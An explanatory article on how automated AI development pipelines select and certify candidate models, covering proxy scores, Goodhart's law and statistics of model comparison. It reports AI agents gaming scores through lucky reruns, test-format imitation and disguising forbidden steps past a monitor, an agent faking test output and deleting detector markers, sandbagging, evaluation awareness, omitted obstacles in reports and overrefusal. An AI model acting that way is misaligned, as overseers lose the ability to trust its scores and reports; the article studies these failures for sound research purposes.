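# How automated AI development selects and certifies new models that may exceed their evaluator

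## What a pipeline decides when it replaces a model

Automated AI development is the use of AI systems to build AI systems, for example by writing training code or running experiments. Much of this work takes the form of a loop. A proposer, which may be a person or an AI system, makes a changed version of a model, called the candidate. An evaluator compares the candidate with the incumbent, the model currently in use. The evaluator includes the tests, whatever grades the answers, and the rule that turns the grades into a verdict. The pipeline then either promotes the candidate, meaning that it replaces the incumbent, or discards it. The next round starts from whichever model was kept.

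Most candidates are checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) saved during training. Others change the architecture, the structure of the network itself, which usually requires fresh training. To compare a candidate with the incumbent, developers commonly use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, then uses the project's own tests to check whether the model's fix works. Where no such test exists, a judge, either a person or another model, has to grade the output. Ground truth is the correct answer or the real outcome, known independently of any judge's verdict.

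A recent experiment ran the whole loop on one graphics chip. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, along with graded math practice problems. The model could edit itself and run the edited version up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing the edit. In eight reported sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model had never seen. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

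People still make the main decisions at the large laboratories, though AI systems now do much of the work that leads up to them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from 1% in March. Leading is the second-highest level on a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI. It means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation in mid-August, but more than half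 of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

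Suppose a pipeline runs two models on the same 1,000 tasks to decide whether the candidate should replace the incumbent. The incumbent solves 800 and the candidate solves 820. The candidate may be better, or the 20 extra tasks may be luck, which is a statistical question. The totals also don't show which tasks each model solved. The candidate may have solved the same 800 tasks and 20 more, or it may have solved 120 that the incumbent failed and failed 100 that the incumbent solved. A person or a program also had to mark all 2,000 answers.

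### The AlphaGo Zero gate

AlphaGo Zero is a well-known case in which the scoring was beyond dispute. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes this DeepMind program, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Training produced a new checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each checkpoint played 400 games against the best network so far, with both players using the same amount of search per move. If the checkpoint won more than 55% of the games, it became the best network. It then generated the self-play games from which later checkpoints learned, 25,000 per iteration, and served as the opponent for the next candidate.

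A candidate had to win at least 221 of 400 games to replace the incumbent. Silver and colleagues set the threshold above one half "to avoid selecting on noise alone". If two players are equally strong and the games are independent, each wins 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A candidate only as strong as the incumbent would therefore reach 221 wins about 2% of the time. The first training run lasted three days and 700,000 steps, and the pipeline made roughly 700 promotion decisions without human intervention.

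The evaluator needed only the rules of Go. A short program that counts the territory at the end of a game could not beat a beginner, but it could rank two players that were both far stronger than any human. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero defeated AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0.

An expert judge might well have done worse. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted them more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within the first day of training. An evaluator that graded candidates on how closely they matched expert play would therefore have promoted the weaker player.

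Matches between networks could also settle questions of architecture. The AlphaGo Zero team trained four networks of different designs on the same set of games and had them play. Using a residual network, a newer design, added more than 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, where a 600-point lead means winning more than 95% of games. Merging the network that proposed moves with the one that estimated who would win added around another 600 points, although it slightly lowered the accuracy of move prediction.

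Later the same year, DeepMind removed the gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which continually updates a single network and always generates games with the latest weights, without first testing them in qualifying matches. AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The two programs also differed in other ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of the gate, but it shows that a self-play system can reach a very high level without one.

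The gate was safe to drop because its purpose was to keep up the quality of the training games. If a bad update slips through, the program plays some poor games, and their results help to correct it. Nobody outside the training run is affected. It would be rash to apply this lesson to a model that thousands of people rely on, or to one that writes the training code for its own successor, because a bad promotion there can do damage before anyone notices.

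### Selection and certification

The AlphaGo Zero gate handled selection by deciding which of two models was better. Certification is the separate task of establishing what anyone can guarantee about the winner, including whether it is safe to use. A certificate consists of a stated guarantee, the assumptions behind it, and the chance of error it allows.

Selection and certification are easy to confuse because they often use the same test scores. Selection compares models with each other, so a selection rule can always produce a winner, even if both models are bad. Certification compares a model with a fixed requirement, which both models may fail. In the running example, the scores of 800 and 820 can be compared to select a model. A certificate might state that the candidate will fail at most one in five tasks of this kind, or that it will never delete a user's files without permission.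 The 1,000 tasks give some evidence about the failure rate but may give none about file deletion.

Errors in selection and certification also differ in how much harm they do. Choosing the wrong model when two are almost equal does very little harm on that occasion. A false guarantee can do serious harm however close the two models are, because people may rely on it to give the model access to systems they would otherwise have kept closed.

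OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 show that a model's capability and its conduct are separate questions. In late September the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done. A higher score on a benchmark of professional tasks would not have resolved these concerns about conduct.

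The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, separately assesses biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to speed up AI development. The blogger thezvi quotes some of its findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had observed regressions in the new models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around their refusals) and adjusted the models in response. The new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Bloomberg relayed the company's claim that the new Astra outperformed a rival's strongest model on multistep professional work. A pipeline that kept only the professional-work score would have recorded an improvement but missed the problems with jailbreak resistance and reporting.

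### How a candidate can exceed its evaluator

As models improve, the evaluator may be weaker than the candidate model it evaluates. How much this matters depends on what the candidate can do that the evaluator cannot.

The mildest case is a candidate that solves tasks the evaluator could not solve itself. This happened in Go and did no harm, because the rules determined who won. Anthropic runs a comparable test whenever it releases a model. The model must make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The evaluator is little more than a clock and a set of checks. It could not speed up any code itself, but it can still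 measure a superhuman programmer as long as the checks catch every shortcut that makes the code faster by making it wrong.

Deciding whether to replace a model gets harder when the evaluator cannot check the candidate's outputs. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 tasks ask for research plans, which have no answer key, and that a judge model grades them. The candidate's 820 then includes every plan that the judge accepted. The candidate could have reached that score by solving more tasks, or by writing 20 more plans with flaws too subtle for the judge to detect. The judge's error can grow worse as the gap between judge and candidate widens.

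OpenAI ran into this limit when it measured its own coding agents. It used an AI classifier to sort the agents' sessions into successes and failures, and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. The published success rates therefore cover only the sessions that the classifier could judge. If the excluded sessions were also more difficult, which seems likely enough, the rates are too high.

Sometimes the evaluator has the skill to check an output but not the time. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code. The company has added an automated Claude reviewer that reads each proposed change before it merges. In a test on old code, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is an improvement, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the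 reviewer would still have let about two thirds through. It also comes from the same family of models that writes most of the new code.

Finally, a candidate may be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. It might act more carefully during a test, or it might perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Better grading solves neither problem, because even if all 820 verdicts were correct, they would show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. AlphaGo Zero did not raise this problem because DeepMind built it to play Go and evaluated it on games of Go.

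The concern is practical for current models. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. These signs do not prove that the model behaved differently because it recognised a test, but they complicate the comparison between an incumbent and its candidate. If the candidate recognises tests more often, some of the difference between 800 and 820 may come from that recognition, and the two totals alone do not show how much.

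## The proxy scores that stand in for "better"

In the running example, the scores of 800 and 820 count solved tasks. Developers want to know how useful the candidate will be in the months after its release, on work that nobody has written down yet, and how much trouble it will cause. Nobody can measure that at promotion, because most of it has not happened yet. A month-long trial with real users would capture some of it, but a pipeline that produces hundreds of candidates cannot wait a month for each one. It relies instead on a proxy, a quantity it can measure quickly that usually rises and falls with the quality developers want.

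Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is about the simplest pipeline of this kind. As *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes it, an agent repeatedly changes a training script, scores the outcome, and then decides whether the change stays. Because that decision depends only on the score, the loop keeps a change that raises the score but harms the model, and discards one that helps the model but lowers the score.

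Developers often chain several proxies together. A small model's loss stands in for a large model's loss, which stands in for a benchmark score, which stands in for usefulness. A new training recipe that leads on the first proxy has to keep its lead at every later step, or developers will have picked the wrong recipe.

### Validation loss

A language model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at each step is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if *p* is 1/2, and 2.30 nats if *p* is 1/10. Validation loss is the average loss per token on text the model did not train on. Because every token contributes to it, it can reveal differences between models that a benchmark of a thousand questions would miss.

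Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue for trusting validation loss. They build on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. When they tested two transformer designs, accuracy on several simple benchmarks followed a single trend against loss. Changing the data breaks this link, because a model can get better at predicting the validation text just by having read more text like it. Loss is therefore a poor way to judge a proposer that is free to change the training data.

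Even among models pretrained on the same data, the one with the lowest pretraining loss may not be the best after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, the long-standing default optimiser, with Muon, a newer one. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The researchers pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 million to 600 million weights and ran 29,000 fine-tuning experiments on them. The Muon models consistently reached lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned the fine-tuning task better and forgot less of what they already knew.

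On a dataset of maths questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 training tokens per weight in the smallest models, but at only 10 in the largest. A common rule of thumb for using a training budget well is about 20. A loop that kept whichever optimiser gave the lower loss would have chosen Muon every time, which would usually have been a mistake for the larger models. This result is compatible with the finding that Lourie and colleagues rely on if loss measures what a pretrained model can already do, but not how well it will respond to further training.

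### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Testing every idea at full size would take far too much compute. When training data grows in proportion to model size, the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Developers therefore try ideas on small models and hope that the best one is still the best at full size.

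*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small training runs correctly predict which of two data recipes will produce the better large model. The team trained models on 25 recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights. For every pair of recipes, they checked whether the one that looked better at a small size was also better at 1 billion weights, as judged by ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Models with 150 million weights got about 80% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for random guessing, and used roughly 2% of the compute of the full-size runs. They still got around 60 of the 300 possible pairs wrong, so small trials are useful for discarding weak recipes but unreliable for choosing between the last two.

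Some of the disagreement comes from how people train the small models. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 data recipes on a model with 125 million weights and again on models with a billion, which they tuned separately for each recipe. When the small model used a standard learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the two rankings disagreed badly. Raising the rate slightly swapped the order of two versions of the same dataset. When they cut the small model's learning rate to a thirtieth of the standard value, the rank correlation with the large models rose above 0.95, where 1 means an identical order.

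In their explanation, a single training step of size η changes the validation loss by about −η*a* + ½η²*b*. Here *a* measures how well the training direction lines up with the direction that lowers validation loss, and *b* measures how sharply the loss curves upward along the training direction. Suppose one recipe has *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, and another has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 2. With η = 0.01, the first recipe lowers the loss more, by 0.0095 compared with 0.0079. With η = 0.1, the second lowers it more, by 0.07 compared with 0.05. The tiny learning rate removes most of the curvature term, which depends heavily on settings that engineers will retune for the large model anyway.

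A small model can stand in for a large one only down to a certain size. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes to training data affect large and small models in much the same way, even when the small model is 175 times smaller. Models 370 times smaller tended to predict the large model's behaviour poorly.

Small models are also more sensitive to their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Lourie and colleagues picked settings at random and counted how many came close to the best achievable loss. At 4 million weights 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only four settings at each size, they could see no regular relation between size and loss. They needed 256 to estimate the relation accurately.

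This matters for automated loops because the proposer has an incentive to tune its candidate but not to retune the incumbent. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that comparisons that left the older method untuned overstated the gain from one variant of Muon roughly tenfold. The small gain that remained after proper tuning seemed to grow with model size, although that trend is based on only three model sizes, all tiny.

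### Why a design can lose small and win large

Part of the design of MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network, uses weights without adding much capacity when the network is narrow. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) finds that this overhead is a serious handicap below a million weights but becomes negligible in wide networks. A pipeline that tested only tiny models would reject the design for a problem that barely affects large ones.

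A benefit and a harm can also grow at different rates as models get larger. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) studied how many times to repeat a scarce 100-million-token dataset during training. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes beat 8 in models with 50 million weights. In models with 80 million weights, 8 passes did better. With 520 million weights, 8 passes won by about half a nat in all 12 paired comparisons, using half the training tokens. Longer training helps models of every size, but larger models memorise the repeated text more easily, and beyond some point memorising it hurts predictions on new text.

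Wang and Kanamori also show why more careful measurement at small scale doesn't solve this. Suppose recipe B leads recipe A by *m* at the small size. Scaling up changes each recipe's loss, and the order reverses if A's change is better than B's by more than *m*. More runs at the small size estimate *m* more precisely, but they don't measure either change. Trends across several sizes give some information about the changes. The researchers used models of 35, 50 and 80 million weights to shortlist three repetition counts out of seven. On each of two further datasets, the shortlist contained the best count at 520 million weights. Reusing the winner from 80 million would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats on one dataset and 2.49 on the other.

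Short runs can mislead in the same way as small models. A family of optimisers called Hyperball starts slightly behind the standard method and overtakes it only late in training, when the learning rate falls. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that its lead grows with the length of the run. A loop that stopped each trial early to save money would discard Hyperball.

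A made-up example shows how long such a reversal can stay hidden. Design A has an avoidable loss of 1.0 at 10 million weights, and that loss falls by 20% with every tenfold increase in size. Design B starts at 1.2, but its loss falls by 25%. B is worse at 10 million weights, at 100 million (0.90 against 0.80) and at a billion (0.675 against 0.64), but better at 10 billion (0.506 against 0.512). Only someone who compared results at several of the smaller sizes would have seen the gap shrinking.

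### Extrapolation and benchmark suites

The natural remedy is to fit a curve to results at several small sizes and extrapolate to the large one. A standard scaling law gives the loss as *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of data, and *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. At very large sizes *E* determines the comparison, but small runs contain little information about it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law several times to separate samples of 128 runs at each small size. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, and their values of *E* differed widely.

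Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two places to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. "Pre-norm" designs put them before each block and "post-norm" designs put them after. The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. In the new experiments, pre-norm scaled better over the sizes tested. The fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win if each design had its own *E*, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both shared one. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was ahead where they had data and was easier to tune at every size. An automated loop that used only the extrapolated number could not have made that judgment. For choosing training data, fitting curves has so far not been worth the extra complexity, since Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing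 it and none beat ranking the recipes at one small size.

Benchmark suites get closer to the goal than loss does, since the model has to answer questions or write code that runs. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that loss on generic text tracks benchmark performance poorly, but also that small models' benchmark accuracy is noisy or no better than chance. Magnusson and colleagues found that recording the probability a model gives to the correct answer partly solves this problem. A model that raises this probability from 5% to 15% has learned something, but its accuracy doesn't change if it still prefers a wrong answer. With this measure, predictions from small models on two coding benchmarks went from nearly useless to correct for about 80% of pairs. Two maths benchmarks showed no such gain.

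### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a pipeline with much stronger defences around its proxy. The proposers are agents running Claude Opus 4.8, tasked with training small open models to stop showing ten alignment failures. These are ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions, such as deceiving users.

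After four agents had surveyed the literature, five others worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper. The system froze the paper before the agent saw any results, so the agent could not rewrite its reasoning to fit the score.

A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, copied answers from the agent or another frontier model, or generated training data with a larger model. A second monitor rejected code that did not match the write-up. Any edit to approved code required another review. The approved method then had about 30 minutes on a single graphics chip to train the target model.

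A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test questions. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed: (new score − original score) / (1 − original score). A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0.20. A method that left any benchmark at or below its original level scored zero overall.

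The evaluator also disqualified models that had clearly got worse at general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. This check catches large drops better than modest ones. One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden in an account that the agents had no permission to read. At the end, the researchers selected the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. They then audited it with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents adversarial conversations and a judge model rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The Petri scores are the cleanest evidence in the main study because they played no part in choosing the method.

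| Alignment failure | Headroom closed by the winning method | Size of the larger model, relative to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2× |
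| Sycophancy | 26% | 2× |

The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. In the Petri audits, the selected methods improved behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also held when the researchers applied each selected method to a larger model. This last test is easier than the one in *DataDecide* because it compares each selected method only with doing nothing. Another of the 150 or so methods tried for a typical failure might have done better at the larger size.

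An earlier Anthropic experiment, from April 2026, shows that gains on a proxy score can fail to transfer to production models at all. In the experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine Claude instances worked on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. Anthropic scored them on how much of the performance gap they recovered, where 1.0 meant that a method did as well as training on the true answers. The instances far outperformed human researchers. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the effect disappeared when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models.

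The August study included one trial on a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures at once in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score in this trial, so, unlike the audits in the main study, the 65% is not an independent measure.

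Chen and colleagues also note that all their measures are proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and that these measures cover only failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can detect. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they acknowledge that the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

### Goodhart's law

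The usual statement of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four ways this happens. Anthropic's study contains an example of each.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in a score. A score reflects both quality and luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Chen and colleagues warn that their best result for each failure is too high because it is the maximum of many noisy scores.

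In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at the extremes. Among ordinary models, the one that gives harmful help less often is usually safer, but a model that refuses everything has the lowest possible rate of harmful help. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench, the methods that passed a check for excessive refusal closed 28.6% of the headroom, while those that failed it closed 80.1%. Without that check, the pipeline would have promoted models that refused harmless requests.

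Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A model that can resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material it reads) will score well on a test of prompt injection, but training can also raise the score by teaching the model patterns specific to that test. A team of agents that optimised only one such benchmark closed 70.9% of the headroom on it. On two related benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the headroom on one and lowered the score on the other (−11.9%). The main study makes it harder to raise the score this way by using several benchmarks and a geometric mean.

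The study's leaderboard gives some reason to doubt that a higher benchmark score always means a better model. For deception, the researchers audited the method at the bottom of the ranking, one a tenth of the way up, one near the middle, and the winner. Their Petri scores, where lower is better, were 8.1, 7.0, 5.4 and 5.7, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model. The worst method had slightly raised its benchmark score while making the model more deceptive, and the audit detected no improvement between the middle of the ranking and the top. For prompt injection, the scores were 7.8, 5.6, 2.5 and 2.1. Four methods for each type of failure are too few to show whether the benchmarks had run out of useful signal, the small target models had reached their limit, or progress had slowed.

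The remaining variety, adversarial Goodhart, occurs when another agent with its own goals learns what the proxy rewards and exploits it. In an automated pipeline, that agent can be the proposer or the candidate. The candidate might also sandbag, deliberately lowering its own score.

### Proposers that game the score

Chen and colleagues scanned the records of 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' written reasoning, for signs of cheating. They confirmed it in 39 cases, or 2.4%, and excluded them. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model so that noise in the scoring might produce a better result. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, an agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark. In 8, an agent disguised a forbidden step to get the method past the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group.

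Only one of the 39 reached the top three on a leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. The 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, so the true rate could be higher. The agents were also easy to catch because they wrote down their intentions and, as the researchers say, were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming tasks, interfered with its own evaluator more directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, report that it raised its score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. They also report that the agent sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests and made up the output. They set the system to work on this problem and scored candidates with a detector that looked for special markers in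 the agent's logs. One candidate got a perfect score without solving the problem by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

The detector failed because it depended on logs that the candidate could edit. Anthropic's pipeline prevents this tampering by having the agent hand over only a trained model, which a separate program scores. Separate scoring doesn't address lucky reruns or imitation of the test format, because both can raise the score without tampering.

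### Contamination

A score can also be wrong without any attempt to cheat if the test is contaminated, meaning that its questions or answers ended up in a model's training data, often because someone posted them on the web. In the running example, suppose 100 of the 1,000 tasks leaked into the candidate's training data. The incumbent solves 80 of those 100, while the candidate has memorised the answers and gets all 100 right. Each model solves 720 of the other 900 tasks. The candidate therefore scores 820 to the incumbent's 800, although it is better only on the 100 leaked tasks.

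Anthropic's agents all started from a fixed target model and compared the trained version with the original. If that model's training data included some of the test questions, both versions had the same advantage. A pipeline that compares an incumbent with a candidate pretrained from scratch on newer web data lacks this protection, because the newer data is more likely to contain the test questions.

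## Telling a better model from a lucky score

A test with clean questions and a perfect answer key can still rank two models in the wrong order. In the running example, the candidate solved 820 tasks and the incumbent 800, but another 1,000 tasks of the same kind would have given a different gap. A single comparison on tasks that no earlier decision has used is the simplest case to analyse, because reusing a test set creates further errors.

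### Scoring both models on the same tasks

If the pipeline drew a separate random set of 1,000 tasks for each model, one model might get an easier set. The standard error of a score, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks. This is 1.26 points for the incumbent and 1.21 for the candidate. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error of the difference is 1.75 points, and a lead of 2 points would be weak evidence that the candidate is better.

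If both models attempt the same tasks, an easy set helps them equally. Suppose that, out of 1,000 tasks, both models solved 760 and both failed 140. Those 900 tasks add nothing to the difference between their scores. The difference comes from the other 100, called discordant tasks, which one model solved and the other failed. The candidate solved 60 of these, and the other model solved 40.

With *b* gains and *c* losses, the standard error of the difference is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, or 1.0 point here. Testing the models on separate task sets would take about 3,100 tasks per model to reach the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired comparison where practical, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models and pairing therefore improves precision without extra data.

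The sign test gives the probability of doing at least as well as 60 gains and 40 losses if the two models were equally good. Each discordant task would then be as likely to favour one model as the other, so the probability is the same as that of getting 60 or more heads in 100 coin tosses, about 0.028. This one-sided test suits a pipeline that acts only when the candidate looks better. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, gives 0.057.

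The same totals of 800 and 820 can be much stronger or weaker evidence than this:

| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Standard error of the difference | One-sided sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.4 points | 0.000001 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.0 points | 0.028 |
| 120 | 100 | 1.5 points | 0.10 |

The chance that the candidate is no better than the incumbent can differ from 0.028, because it also depends on how good the proposer's candidates usually are, and most of them may be bad. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposals improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting.

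Hu and Tang also give a rule for taking this into account. Suppose the true effects of proposals follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation *s*, and each measurement has an independent error of size *e*. To maximise the expected improvement from one decision, the pipeline should promote a candidate only if its measured gain exceeds −μ*e*²/*s*². If the average proposal lowers performance by 2 points, and *s* and *e* are both 1 point, the threshold is 2 points, and the candidate in the running example has an expected true gain of zero. If the proposer tries bolder changes, whose effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the threshold drops to half a point.

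### The smallest difference a test can detect

Before running a comparison, developers can work out how large a gain it is likely to reveal. If a share *d* of the *n* tasks will be discordant, the minimum detectable difference is approximately

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(*d*/*n*).

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With 1,000 tasks and *d* = 0.1, δ is 2.8 points. A true gain of 2 points would pass this test only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,960 tasks, and a 1-point gain would take about 7,850, because halving the detectable difference requires four times as many tasks.

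A change that alters few answers is easier to assess. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about long videos, adding evidence to the model's input altered far fewer verdicts than selecting different video frames did. A 3-point gain from added evidence was therefore more informative than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions. The audit also warns that a finding of "no significant difference" between frame-selection methods on 200 questions establishes very little. A pipeline that treats such a finding as proof that a candidate is harmless will accept candidates that perform worse.

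### Noise from tasks, answers and training

The formulas above treat each task as an independent draw from a large pool, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or the same maths problem in ten languages. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Treating the questions as independent gave 0.44, while allowing for the groups gave 1.34. In the running example, suppose the 1,000 tasks came from 100 codebases with ten tasks each, and that all ten tasks from a codebase always favoured the same model or neither. The standard error would rise from 1.0 to 3.2 points, and the candidate's lead would be very weak evidence that it is the better model.

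A model's score also depends on chance in its answers. A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, two runs will disagree on about 50 of them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from the data noise that comes from sampling the questions, and the two variances add up to the total. Pairing two models' results by question reduces data noise, and averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise.

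Miller considers a case where a model's chance of solving a question is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance per question is then 1/12 from the choice of questions plus 1/(6*K*) from randomness in the answers, where *K* is the number of answers per question. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Making the model always give its most probable answer doesn't reduce the total. In Miller's true-or-false version of this case, the answers stop varying, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4, the same total as with one randomly sampled answer per question.

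Training also adds noise. A random seed determines a network's starting weights and often the order of its training data, so running the same training script with two seeds produces two slightly different models. A larger test measures each model more accurately, but it doesn't measure how the script would have done with other seeds. Suppose the seed moves a model's true accuracy by 1 point either way. With one training run per script, the seeds alone create an error of 1.4 points in the difference between two scripts. Testing on only 1,000 tasks raises the total error to 1.7 points, and a million tasks would only bring it back to about 1.4. Reducing it further requires more training runs.

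Whether seed noise matters depends on what the pipeline promotes. If it deploys a particular checkpoint, any improvement from a lucky seed is part of that checkpoint, and users benefit from it. If it promotes a change to the training script, as Karpathy's Autoresearch does, that improvement disappears the next time someone trains a model with the script.

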